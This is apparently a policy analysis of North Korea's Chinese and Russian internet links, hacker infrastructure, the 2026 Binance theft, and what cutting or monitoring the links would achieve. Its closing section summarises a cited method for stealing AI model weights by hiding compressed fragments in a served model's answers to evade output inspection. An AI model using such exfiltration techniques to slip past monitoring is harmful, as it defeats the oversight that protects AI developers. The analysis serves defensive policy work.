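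The researchers used Team Cymru's data to trace back through the group's relays and repeatedly found the same Russian addresses in the deeper layers. Occasionally, one of these addresses connected directly to the group's servers, which Trend Micro took to be a mistake that exposed the operator's real address. The company also obtained January 2025 records from a hijacked cloud computer. They showed that someone had used it from one of the Russian addresses to reach job sites, chat services and cryptocurrency wallets.

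All the addresses belong to TransTeleCom's autonomous system, AS20485:

| Addresses | Name on the record | Registered location | Registration date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188.43.136.0/24 | KPOST-NET2 | Khabarovsk | 12 September 2017 |
| 83.234.227.0/24 | SKYFREIGHT-NET | Khasan | 2 June 2023 |
| 80.237.84.0/24 | KPOST-NET | Khasan | 7 September 2024 |
| 80.237.87.0/24 | SKYFREIGHT-NET | Khasan | 11 December 2024 |
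| 188.43.33.249 to 188.43.33.253 | Generic name | Unknown | Unknown |

That makes 1,029 addresses, slightly more than North Korea has in its own name, although the hackers may use only some of them. Khasan is the Russian town at the railway bridge to North Korea. Khabarovsk is about 700 kilometres from the border and has a North Korean minority. The Khabarovsk range dates from 19 days before Star JV's first route through TransTeleCom appeared. "KPOST" may refer to Korea Posts and Telecommunications Corporation, which signed the 2009 agreement with TransTeleCom, but the name alone is weak evidence.

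Trend Micro had only low confidence that North Korean IT workers abroad use two addresses in the Khabarovsk range to report home. It based this assessment on the fact that they behave much like two addresses in North Korea's own range, and that computers in China, Russia, Pakistan and elsewhere had connected to them. It had low to medium confidence that North Korean and Russian organisations were deliberately cooperating or sharing equipment. Its broader hypothesis was that important North Korean operations run from or through Khasan and Khabarovsk.

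If the low-confidence finding is right, workers abroad have contact points on both carriers' networks. Two are North Korean addresses, 175.45.176.21 and 175.45.176.22, in the range that China Unicom serves, and the other two are on TransTeleCom's network. Workers who lost one pair could still use the other.

These findings also mean that Russia may have two kinds of control. As Star JV's upstream provider, TransTeleCom carries traffic for addresses that belong to Star JV. For the ranges in Khasan and Khabarovsk, it is an ordinary internet provider that has given its own addresses to customers. If TransTeleCom dropped Star JV's routes, these customers would stay online, because the rest of the internet reaches them through TransTeleCom's own routes. TransTeleCom could also disconnect them without affecting the North Korean government's connection. They would lose their addresses if they changed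 carrier, because these addresses, unlike Star JV's, are not portable.

An internet provider also normally knows more about a customer than an upstream carrier knows about the users of a network it connects. TransTeleCom should have a contract, a payment record and the location where its cable ends. With these, Moscow could identify who uses the addresses far more easily than it could identify a hacker among everyone behind Star JV.

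The users' location is still unclear. TransTeleCom's line could continue over the bridge, letting people in North Korea use Russian addresses. North Koreans could be working in Khasan itself, a mile from the border. Or the computers there could be relays for people in a third country. Someone recorded training videos for the group, apparently through one of these addresses. Trend Micro thought it plausible that this person was in the same place as the address, but could not tell. The hackers would need a cable into North Korea only in the first case. TransTeleCom could shut off the addresses in all three cases, but the hackers could then look for another provider.

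China has at least one similar arrangement, the small China Netcom range, which Shields counted as North Korean in the Park case. Trend Micro suspected that other parts of Void Dokkaebi worked from China, Pakistan or South America, so even full Russian cooperation might expose only some of the group.

### How many operators work abroad

The MSMT's figure of 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China is the most recent head count. Trend Micro also has data placing workers in Russia and Pakistan, but it does not estimate how many are in each country.

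Most of these people are freelance programmers, not RGB hackers. The figure therefore shows that North Korea can keep a large technical workforce online outside its borders, but it doesn't show what share of its hackers it has sent abroad. Some helpers may not be North Korean. The training videos are in what looks like non-native English and explain basic tasks, such as setting up a server that controls malware. Trend Micro thought the videos were meant for less skilled accomplices outside the core group, possibly foreigners.

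### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a major operation. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) recounted early reports of a break-in through one software engineer's laptop. Binance's report, published on 3 November, described a campaign of about five months that compromised several computers.

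According to Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the hack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team found a developer tool through a search engine and downloaded a version containing malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. Although this break-in failed, the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team, which helped them prepare the next one.

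In September the hackers posed as a project director at a company that did not exist and wrote to another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the company's "chief executive", the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), Binance's security software missed the malware, and the hackers removed traces of how they had got in. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' computers.

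Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The first transfers were worth almost $400 million, and another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed. The blockchain analysis company TRM estimated that most of the total left in about 20 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The hackers then spread the money across about 12,000 wallets, moving it to a new one every 25 seconds. At that pace, the transfers were presumably automated.

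TRM attributed the Binance theft with high confidence to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, partly because it resembled earlier thefts such as the one from Bybit. The FBI and the US Secret Service also blamed TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied any role. Investigators made these attributions without having to show publicly where the hackers had connected from. The FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). These addresses identify wallets rather than computers on the internet, so exchanges and investigators could act on them without knowing the hackers' location. Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November, and the FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion, according to the Associated Press' *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency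 Stolen From Binance* (2026).

The malware on the engineers' computers must have communicated with a machine outside Binance. The final script acted on Binance's own systems and the coins moved on public ledgers, so the stolen money did not have to pass through North Korea's links. But those links could have carried the hackers' research, their messages and video calls with the engineer, and their commands to the malware.

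The published accounts don't show whether any of that traffic crossed the two links. They don't identify the relays, the servers that controlled the malware or the country where the operators were. A team in Pyongyang or China could have carried out the whole operation through relays. North Korea could also have split the work, with fluent English speakers abroad conducting the interviews and specialists at home handling the intrusion. The fake interview and coding test resemble Void Dokkaebi's methods, but several North Korean groups use those methods, so the resemblance doesn't connect the theft to Khasan or Khabarovsk.

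Even when a victim cites IP addresses as evidence, they may not show whether the attack came through North Korea's own links. In a smaller theft a month earlier, in September 2026, hackers took about $387 million from the exchange Bitget. Its chief executive, Gracy Chen, cited IP addresses among the evidence for North Korean involvement, according to Greig's *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform* (2026). Those addresses could have been in North Korea, but they could equally have belonged to relays in other countries that investigators recognised from earlier attacks.

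To trace the Binance hackers further, investigators would need records from the relays or from the carriers behind them. If a relay is in a friendly country, they can often seize it or ask its owner for records. If the trail leads back to Star JV, China Unicom or TransTeleCom holds the records of its traffic.

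## What cutting, filtering or watching the links would do

The mildest step either carrier could take is to hand over those records. China Unicom and TransTeleCom could also block particular addresses, take back the address ranges they have lent to North Koreans, refuse Star JV's route announcements or disconnect the fibre. The harsher steps stop more traffic, but they are harder to hide and affect more people who have nothing to do with hacking.

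| Step | What it stops | What keeps running | Who would notice | How quickly the carrier can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing traffic records | Nothing directly, but it helps victims and police find relays | Everything | Probably nobody, unless the recipients act on the records | It can stop sharing, but can't take back what it has shared |
| Blocking chosen addresses | Connections to or from those addresses | All other traffic | The users affected; BGP data look normal | Within minutes |
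| Taking back lent ranges | Connections from those ranges, until the users find other addresses | Star JV's own 1,024 addresses | The customers, and anyone who checks the registration records | Quickly, unless another customer already has the range |
| Refusing Star JV's routes | Replies to ranges that only this carrier serves | Lent ranges, the other carrier's ranges and the intranet | Anyone watching BGP | Within minutes |
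| Disconnecting the fibre | Everything on that cable | The other carrier's link, satellite links and the intranet | Anyone watching BGP | Minutes if it turned off a port, days or more if it cut the cable |

### What a carrier can see in encrypted traffic

Most web, chat and remote-control traffic is now encrypted, so copying it would give a carrier little beyond the addresses, sizes and times of the packets. Carriers usually keep flow records rather than the packets. These list each connection's two addresses, its start and end times, the number of bytes sent each way, and port numbers, which can indicate the kind of program in use.

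Large carriers often build these records from a sample, such as one packet in every thousand. A one-gigabyte download takes about 700,000 packets, so the sample would include about 700 of them. A 50-packet login has only about a 5% chance of leaving any trace. Sampled records are therefore good for finding large transfers but poor for finding a hacker typing commands. But a carrier could easily record every connection from a customer as small as Star JV.

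Someone watching the links could also see the names of some websites being visited. A computer usually has to look up a website's address before opening it, and that request often travels unencrypted. The first message of an encrypted web connection also usually includes the site's name in readable form. Newer methods can hide the name in both cases.

Even an outside company can learn a lot from this kind of data. Recorded Future (2024) identified Apple, Samsung and Huawei devices in North Korean traffic, along with games and American, Chinese and Korean social media. It also found people using virtual private networks and, for the first time, services that were probably meant to hide their activity from North Korea's authorities. A carrier would see more, because all of its customer's traffic crosses its equipment.

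When a hacker works through a relay, the carrier's records cover only the first step, but timing can link that step to the next. Suppose the carrier's records show a small burst of data going from Pyongyang to a rented server in Frankfurt at 14:02:07, and the server's records show a command going to a company in California a second later. One match could be a coincidence, but fifty in a week would be hard to attribute to chance. Investigators would need Chinese or Russian records for the first step and German records for the second, plus another set for each extra relay.

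The carrier could help without tracing anyone that far, by sharing a list of the foreign servers that North Korean addresses contact. Companies could then check whether any of those servers had also contacted them. Many matches would be false alarms, because cloud and VPN servers often have thousands of innocent users. The list would also lose its value once the hackers realised that someone was using it.

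### Blocking and reclaiming addresses

Blocking works best against people who can't easily change their IP address. A hacker can rent a new relay within minutes, so blocking the old one achieves little. In North Korea, Star JV puts many users behind a few shared addresses, so a carrier that blocked one would also cut off other users, such as officials reading the news.

A carrier could instead block a type of traffic. Trend Micro found that users of the Russian IP address ranges in Khasan and Khabarovsk connected to rented servers through RDP, Microsoft's system for controlling a computer remotely. TransTeleCom could block RDP from these ranges without affecting ordinary browsing. This would interrupt the users' work for a while, but they could run RDP on a different port or inside an encrypted tunnel. Slowing large uploads and downloads would be harder to get around, though it would barely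 affect someone sending commands.

Taking back the address ranges would be more effective, at least in Russia. The users would have to find another provider or move to Star JV's own addresses, where their traffic would be easier to recognise as North Korean. China could do the same with its small China Netcom range, but there is less public evidence about who uses it now.

### Refusing routes and disconnecting the fibre

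If a carrier refused Star JV's routes, whole address ranges would go offline at once, until Star JV moved them to the other carrier. Disconnecting the fibre would also cut off ranges lent to North Korea and any private lines that use the same cable. BGP data don't show how many cables there are, so there may be more than one to disconnect.

From abroad, it would be hard to tell which of the two a carrier had done, or whether it had done anything. A flood attack, in which many computers send traffic to the same target at once, can produce the same BGP data. Neighbouring routers regularly send each other short messages to confirm that the connection works. If a flood stops these messages for long enough, typically 90 seconds to three minutes, the carrier's router treats the line as dead and automatically withdraws the routes. A power cut at Star JV has the same effect.

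### What past outages show about a cut

Neither carrier is confirmed to have deliberately cut North Korea off. The best available evidence of what a cutoff would do comes from outages with other or unknown causes.

| Date | Most likely cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 December 2014 | Unknown, possibly a flood attack | About 9.5 hours | All four Star JV ranges |
| 27 December 2014 | Unknown | More than 5 hours | The country's internet and, reportedly, mobile 3G |
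| 2017, to about 30 September | Flood attack by US Cyber Command | Individual outages unknown | Servers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau |
| 26 January 2022 | Flood attack, claimed by one American | About 6 hours | The whole country |
| 18 July 2023 | Lost Russian routes or a power shortage | 10 to 25 minutes | Major websites and email; Chinese routes stayed up |
| 18 March 2025 | Faulty routing certificate | More than 16 hours | All four ranges, but only from some foreign networks |
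| 7 June 2025 | Probably an internal fault | About 9 hours | Both links |
| 11 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; two alerts 90 minutes apart | Pyongyang |
| 20–21 October 2026 | Probably a flood attack | About 32 hours, on and off | More than 40 official websites |

The first outage came days after the United States blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. Biddle (2014) reported that all four of the country's networks, which then depended on China Unicom, were offline for nine hours and 31 minutes. According to the security company Imperva, the routes disappeared from the rest of the internet within ten minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014) gave three possible explanations: North Korea had disconnected itself, China had disconnected it, or someone had attacked the network.

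An attack seems the most likely of the three. North Korea Tech's *North Korea’s Internet back after probable attack* (2014) described hours of patchy service before the complete failure, which fits a growing flood of traffic better than a decision in Beijing to cut the link. The attacker may not have been the United States, since Woodward's *A Bad Week for North Korea’s Rickety Internet, But Who’s to Blame?* quoted Madory's view that it would be surprising for a state to need hours to take down such a small network. The outage didn't silence North Korea completely, because NK News' *North Korea’s internet suffers blackout* found that its websites hosted abroad still worked.

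The connection failed again on 27 December. *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014) cites a Chinese state media report that the mobile 3G network also stopped, and CircleID's *Watching North Korea's Internet Connectivity Go Up and Down Via Twitter* (2014) relays measurements of an outage longer than five hours. A foreign carrier can't switch off a domestic phone network by withdrawing routes, so either something had failed inside the country or the state media report meant only the mobile internet service that foreigners in Pyongyang could buy.

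The American operation in 2017 is the only one of these cases in which a state reportedly targeted the hackers themselves. The Diplomat's *How to Make Sense of Offensive US Cyber Operations* (2017) dates its authorisation to shortly after North Korea's missile launches that February and March. US Cyber Command flooded the Reconnaissance General Bureau's servers with traffic to block their internet access, according to SecurityWeek, which drew on a Washington Post report. Officials called the effects temporary and said some hackers had complained that losing access interfered with their work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting North Korea’s Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2017) records the operation as a denial of service, meaning it blocked access without breaking anything.

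The hackers' complaints are evidence that some of them relied on the connection the Americans were flooding, but not that any theft failed. Rustici, writing for the security company Cybereason, criticised the operation for sacrificing intelligence, since offline hackers can't be watched. A cut by China or Russia would have the same drawback.

When the Russian link opened, Fortune (2017) expected it to make the network more resilient to denial-of-service attacks, but in January 2022 one took the whole country offline. NK Pro's *DDOS attack cuts off North Korea’s internet after fifth missile test* found that sites on North Korean servers were largely unreachable from 6 a.m. until noon and that the country's BGP routes had disappeared. It was the second major outage that month. *Why a private US citizen decided to take down North Korea’s internet* (Reddy, 2024) profiled Alejandro Caceres, the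 American hacker who says he did this alone.

If Caceres's account is right, people outside the Chinese and Russian governments can cause short outages, but Beijing and Moscow could keep one going for longer. Someone flooding a network has to keep sending traffic and find new targets as the defenders adapt, whereas a carrier can leave a port switched off for a year with no further effort.

Smaller failures are common enough that it is hard to infer the cause of a new one from the outage alone. Reuters' *North Korea's internet temporarily knocked offline, researcher says* (2022) reported the largest outages in months on 17 November 2022. NK Pro's *North Korean websites and email go offline for hours in possible attack* described a separate outage of about four hours for websites and 204 minutes for incoming email, and left open whether the cause was an attack or a configuration error. NK News'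 *North Korean websites briefly go offline amid wave of internet strategy changes* attributed a few interruptions of up to 15 minutes to apparent maintenance.

The closest North Korea has come to a cut by one carrier was the loss of its Russian routes on 18 July 2023. According to NK News' *Major North Korean websites go offline after problem with Russian data link*, one expert ruled out a cyberattack. But a power failure could explain the outage, and everything was back within 25 minutes, so it is almost no guide to how North Korea would cope with a lasting Russian cut.

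### The faulty certificate of March 2025

The outage of 18 March 2025 better shows what happens when carriers refuse North Korea's routes, because its cause is clear. Address holders can publish a signed certificate, called a Route Origin Authorization, that states which autonomous system may announce a range of addresses and how small the announced pieces may be. Many carriers reject announcements that don't match the certificate.

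At 09:30 UTC a certificate appeared that allowed Star JV's addresses only as a single /22. Star JV was announcing them as four /24s, which made all four invalid. Madory saw carriers begin to drop the routes about six minutes later. Arelion was the first to drop the range that China Unicom served, followed by GTT and Verizon. Three other large networks kept carrying it, and about 100 of the monitoring points Madory used still had a route. PCCW and Zayo were among the carriers that dropped the Russian-served range. The problem lasted until Star JV published correct certificates more than 16 hours later.

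Carriers outside China and Russia can therefore isolate North Korea to some extent without help from either country. But dropping the routes would have done little to stop hacking, because an operator in Pyongyang could reach almost anything through one relay on a network that still had a route. The change instead caused trouble for people trying to open North Korean websites from networks that had dropped the routes. To close the remaining paths, Western governments would have to persuade many more carriers to drop the routes, or get China Unicom and TransTeleCom to stop announcing them.

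### The total outages of 2025 and 2026

On 7 June 2025 North Korea lost both links. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Hit by Major Internet Outage, Likely Due to Internal Cause* reported that the foreign ministry, the main news services and the airline Air Koryo were unreachable and that email failed. Asianet Newsable said the outage lasted nine hours. A joint Chinese and Russian cut would look roughly like this on its first day, though the cause of this outage was probably inside the country.

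The evidence for 11 August 2026 is much weaker. Voidly's *Internet connectivity disruption in North Korea* (2026) contains two automated alerts for Pyongyang, based on a measure of routing that seems to have fallen from its usual 22 to 3 and then to 1. The entry does not establish a cause or when service returned.

The longest recent disruption began at 02:01 GMT on 20 October 2026. *Nearly all North Korean websites go offline in mysterious outage* (Reddy, 2026) found the state news agency and the main newspapers among the sites affected. EFE's *Un experto atribuye a ciberataques la caída de Internet* (2026) reported that service returned after about 32 hours. Madory blamed a flood attack, but told Reuters that Kentik had seen only part of the traffic aimed at the country and could not tell who was behind the attack. Other experts pointed to North Korea's unstable electricity supply. The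 floods started at the same moment as the outages, which is strong evidence for an attack but doesn't rule out a power problem that made things worse.

### Whether the hacking paused

No public evidence shows that North Korean hacking stopped during any of these outages. The complaints from 2017 suggest that some operators lost working time, but the Binance theft suggests that hacking could continue. By the exchange's account, the hackers took over two wallet developers' computers on 20 October 2026, the day the 32-hour disruption began.

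A team in Pyongyang without a connection could not have done that. But the published account doesn't give the hour, and the outage was intermittent. The outage took down websites, but some outgoing connections may have survived. The hackers could have worked during a gap, used another connection or been abroad. The coincidence is a reason to doubt that a day's disruption would stop a major operation, but it doesn't show where the hackers were.

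Short outages can't show whether cutting the links would disrupt hacking, because hacking campaigns last much longer. The Binance campaign took about five months, and a 32-hour outage is less than 1% of that. Malware already installed can keep collecting files and sending them to a server in a third country while its operators are offline, and they can retrieve the files when the connection returns. Victims also often learn of a break-in weeks later and can't always date each step.

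A gap in known thefts during an outage would prove little either. Suppose North Korean hackers carried out an average of one noticeable theft a week, at random times. Even if outages had no effect, there would be about a 94% chance of no theft during the nine-and-a-half-hour outage of December 2014, and an 83% chance during the 32-hour outage of October 2026. Researchers would need dozens of outages, with reliable times for each theft, to detect even a large effect.

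### Two longer cut-offs

Longer cut-offs elsewhere show more about how people adapt. McColo was a California hosting company whose customers ran servers controlling several of the world's largest botnets, networks of infected computers used to send spam. On 11 November 2008, its two main upstream providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it. Spam worldwide fell immediately, by between half and three-quarters in most estimates.

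Four days later McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, TeliaSonera. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used those hours to point their infected computers at new servers in Russia. Google, which filtered email for businesses, reported that spam had returned to roughly its earlier volume by late March 2009.

Cutting off McColo reduced spam for four and a half months, which is a substantial delay, though people often cite the case as proof that cutting off criminals is pointless. If spam fell by 70% and then recovered at a steady rate, the cut prevented about a third of the spam that would otherwise have been sent in that period. McColo's brief reconnection suggests that if one carrier left a path open for even a few hours during a cut to North Korea's links, hackers could use it to move their operations.

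On 5 February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel to border areas of Myanmar where criminal groups run guarded compounds. Workers in the compounds, many of them trafficked, defraud people around the world over the internet. The groups turned to generators and to terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres.

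Thailand's cut only partly explains why the compounds had Starlink terminals. Wired magazine examined mobile-phone data that showed Starlink connections at eight compounds between November 2024 and the start of February 2025, so some already had a substitute when Thailand acted. The 2,500 figure is a count of the terminals SpaceX switched off eight months later, so it doesn't show how many the compounds bought in response.

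North Korea differs from both cases in ways that mostly favour the hackers. McColo's network contained the servers that controlled the botnets, so disconnecting it left the infected computers without instructions. North Korea's hackers usually put such servers in third countries, where they would keep running if the country's links were cut, and the operators would need only one way to reach them. The scam compounds needed enough capacity for thousands of workers, while a hacking team could manage with a slow satellite link or work from a flat in another country, as some of its colleagues already do.

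A criminal group in Myanmar could buy satellite terminals on a busy smuggling market, but there is no sign of a similar supply in North Korea. If satellite companies learned that North Korea was a customer, the United States would probably press them hard to cut it off. Moving experienced operators abroad would take time and expose them to foreign police, and some might defect. A complete cut by both carriers could plausibly disrupt teams in Pyongyang for weeks, while a cut by only one would probably disrupt them for days at most.

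### Who would lose, and what a threat would be worth

Few ordinary North Koreans are online, so a cut would hurt leaders and senior officials most. In 2017 their traffic peaked on Saturday nights and early Sunday mornings, mostly because of games and streaming. By 2018 use had shifted towards weekdays, and Recorded Future concluded that the internet had become a bigger part of the leaders' working day. If that trend has continued, a cut now would hurt them more than the one in 2014 did.

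State bodies would lose email and their main way of publishing for foreign readers. They could host more of their websites abroad, as some did in 2014, but they would still need a way to send new material out. Diplomats and analysts would also be affected, because they read the state news agency closely for signs of policy changes. *Fixing North Korea's KCNA Webpage* (Izbicki, 2022) describes Skype calls with programmers in North Korea, including one about a fault that had kept Google from searching the agency's articles. A long cut would end that kind of contact.

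The threat of a cut is much weaker if only one government makes it, because North Korea could move its traffic to the other carrier. It made a similar switch on 29 June 2024, when its state television moved from a Chinese satellite to a Russian one shortly after Vladimir Putin's visit, according to Charter 97's *DPRK Turns Down Chinese Satellite In Favour Of Russian One*. If Beijing and Moscow made the threat together, North Korea would risk losing the whole connection.

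Cutting the links briefly would not be much of a threat. North Korea has had outages of nine, 16 and 32 hours without any known change in its behaviour, so a threat would have to involve weeks or months offline. China also has much stronger ways to apply pressure. Its trade with North Korea reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest monthly figure in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). Losing even part of that trade would affect food, fuel and industry, whereas an internet cut would mainly affect the elite.

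The threat's effect would depend on the demand attached to it. Ending all hacking would cost North Korea more than $2 billion a year, judging by its cryptocurrency thefts in 2025, and its leaders are unlikely to value their internet connection that highly. Leaving AI companies alone would cost far less, because North Korea could go on stealing cryptocurrency. A joint threat of a long cut might win that narrower concession, if China and Russia could tell when North Korea had broken its promise.

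## Whether stolen model weights would have to cross the links

North Korean hackers could steal a model's weights and use them without sending the file through China Unicom or TransTeleCom. They would copy the weights from the AI company's servers to a computer they control, which is usually outside North Korea. The weights would cross the links only if the hackers then sent them on to North Korea over the internet.

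### From the laboratory to a machine that can run the model

| Step | What would cross North Korea's links | What a carrier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the company | Commands, if the operators are in North Korea | Record or block the connection to the first relay |
| Copying the weights to a staging server | At most the command to start | Nothing once the copying is under way |
| Moving the copy to a rented machine abroad | At most a few commands | Record or block the connection to that machine |
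| Sending the copy to North Korea online | The whole file | Record, slow or block the transfer |
| Carrying the copy home on a drive | Nothing | Nothing |
| Using a copy abroad from Pyongyang | Questions and answers, mostly text | Record or block the connection to that machine |

Getting the file out of the company is likely to be the hardest of these steps. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a case in which hackers have already taken over a server that answers customers' questions. The company inspects everything the server sends out, so the hackers open fake customer accounts and hide small pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The number of days they need is

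T = S / (E × N × s),

where S is the size of the file, E the amount of data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing on any one day, the hackers succeed with probability (1 − p)^T.

Suppose the full file would take 200 days to steal and the company has a 1% chance per day of noticing. The hackers then have about a 13% chance of finishing. If they shrink the file to a sixteenth of its size, they need only 12.5 days and their chance rises to 88%. The speed of North Korea's connection doesn't affect these odds, because the answers go to accounts the hackers can open from any country.

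*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, but it does not analyze some other routes, such as uploading the weights through a developer's laptop or stealing the device that holds them. The laptop route is worth taking seriously because employers give North Korea's fake IT workers a laptop and a login. Whether that login gives access to the weights depends on the company.

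### How long a terabyte takes

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours.

| Speed of the line | 1 terabyte | The same model at 1.15 bits per parameter (144 gigabytes) |
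|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 32 hours |

The right-hand column uses a compression level that Brown and colleagues tested. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list, so the file stores little more than the entry's number. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. The compressed model is too damaged to use until the thief repairs it with further training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, repaired using about 0.01% as much text as its original training, lost only 1.6% in accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test.

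A frontier model might lose more of its ability when compressed this way. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits per parameter and repaired it with much less text, it answered 48.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, where guessing gets about 25%. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the model answered questions. The repair also takes several times as much memory as running the model. Heavy compression therefore suits a thief who can rent a lot of computing power, and such a thief has less need to bring the file to North Korea.

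Neither carrier has published its line's capacity, so the best available estimate comes from how the connection is used. North Koreans already use it for games and streaming, and 20 people watching high-definition video at the same time would need about 100 megabits per second in total. The speed in the 10-megabit row is therefore probably too low for the country as a whole, although it might be realistic for a satellite link or for a hacking unit that shares the line with everyone else.

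At any of these speeds, limited bandwidth would delay the transfer by hours or days but not prevent it. It would be an obstacle for much larger files, because a petabyte of training video would take about two and a half years to transfer at 100 megabits per second. North Korea could therefore import a finished model over its links far more easily than the data to train one.

### Whether a carrier would notice

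A terabyte arriving at full speed from one foreign server would stand out on a network about as busy as a medium-sized company's, even in sampled flow records. But the hackers could spread the transfer over 30 days, which would average about 3 megabits per second, less than one high-definition video stream. They could also divide it among several foreign servers and send part of it through each carrier.

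Encryption would hide the file's contents, so a carrier that noticed a large download could not easily distinguish model weights from films, games or a backup, all of which people in Pyongyang might download. It would have a much better chance if the victim had identified the staging server and passed on its address. If the victim had discovered the theft in time, the carrier could then search its records for that address or block it.

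Blocking the transfer partway could help a little, because a fraction of the weights is worth far less than the whole set. But ordinary file-transfer programs can resume where they stopped, and the staging server would still hold the complete copy. The hackers could continue through the other carrier or send someone to fetch the copy.

Stolen model weights could cross the border on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold several terabytes. A courier who takes a day to carry one terabyte across matches a line running at 93 megabits per second and leaves no network record. North Korea's helpers already send computer equipment across borders. NBC News reported that Christina Chapman, an American who kept more than 90 company laptops at home for North Korean IT workers to use remotely, also arranged several shipments of devices to China. Nobody has said that those devices held model weights, but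 a drive holding weights could travel the same way.

### What it takes to run a frontier model

A model runs extremely slowly unless the computer holds its weights in memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That is enough for a one-terabyte model and a little more for the text it is working on. With 24-gigabyte gaming graphics cards, the thief would need at least 42, and the connections between them would slow the model down. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these requirements, usually with some loss of quality.

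North Korea could probably assemble one such machine. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports that the country imports large quantities of electronic equipment for hacking and AI development. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI models. South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy found that the North relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips, according to a summary by Ground News (2026). According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), an earlier report from the same institute described research on small algorithms that need little electricity or data, which is the kind of research a country does when it lacks large data centres.

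The shortage of chips would limit how many people could use the model and for how many tasks. One server might be enough for a few dozen hackers who want help writing malware, but not for thousands of copies of the model doing research at once. So the shortage is a weaker barrier to hacking, North Korea's most likely use of a stolen model, than to more ambitious uses.

Renting is the simpler option. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* reports on an earlier study by Haek Kim, who argued that North Korea could get around sanctions by leasing computing power from cloud companies. Kim wanted those companies to check their customers more carefully. The hackers could rent through a front company or in a stolen name, as the IT workers do when they apply for jobs. The weights could then go from the staging server to the rented machine over fast lines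 between data centres, where a terabyte might take a couple of hours.

Operators in Pyongyang would still need a connection to use a model running abroad, but it would carry very little data. A 500-word page is about 3 kilobytes of text, so ten thousand pages a day would come to 30 megabytes, about as much as a minute of high-definition video. The operators could hide this connection behind relays, as with their other connections.

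### How Kimsuky runs models now

The best public evidence of how North Korean hackers run AI models themselves comes from an August 2026 report by Genians, a South Korean security company. Genians spent months examining logs from servers used by Kimsuky, an espionage group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The hackers used the servers to develop and control malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

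The hackers had installed three programs for running language models on one's own computer: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had created the key files it makes when it first starts, which shows that someone had run it. In GPT4All, the hackers had set up a feature that lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers. Genians pointed out that this could help them find the valuable parts of a large amount of stolen material. They had also collected software for running models on GPUs and for building AI agents, along with Korean-language tutorials.

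Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained or modified a model, such as large training datasets or fine-tuned model files. It concluded that the group was still learning to build publicly available models into its tools. The group also used a commercial service, ChatGPT. One operator wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT.

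Anyone can download the models that these programs run, so Kimsuky had no need to steal them. This reduces the incentive to steal weights, at least for routine work. But the hackers' interest in local models shows why a stolen frontier model might appeal to them, since they could use it on their own machine without sending their questions to an American company.

The findings provide little evidence about whether local models depend on the two links. One of the servers that Kimsuky's malware contacted had an address in South Korea, but Genians did not establish where the machines running the models were. The logs listed one computer's manufacturer as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of tablets and phones, but Genians did not consider that enough to locate the computer. If the machines were outside North Korea, Kimsuky was already running models abroad, which would also be the best arrangement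 for a stolen model. If they were in Pyongyang, the hackers would have needed the links to download the models but not to run them.

### Hosting and hardware as a control point

If the weights are on a rented machine in China or Russia, the hosting company has far more control over them than China Unicom or TransTeleCom has. It can switch the machine off, keep its disks as evidence and look up who paid for it. It can do the same when the hackers work from Shenyang or Vladivostok and their traffic doesn't pass through Star JV. A customer who rents eight of the most expensive chips for weeks is also easier to spot than one who opens an encrypted connection.

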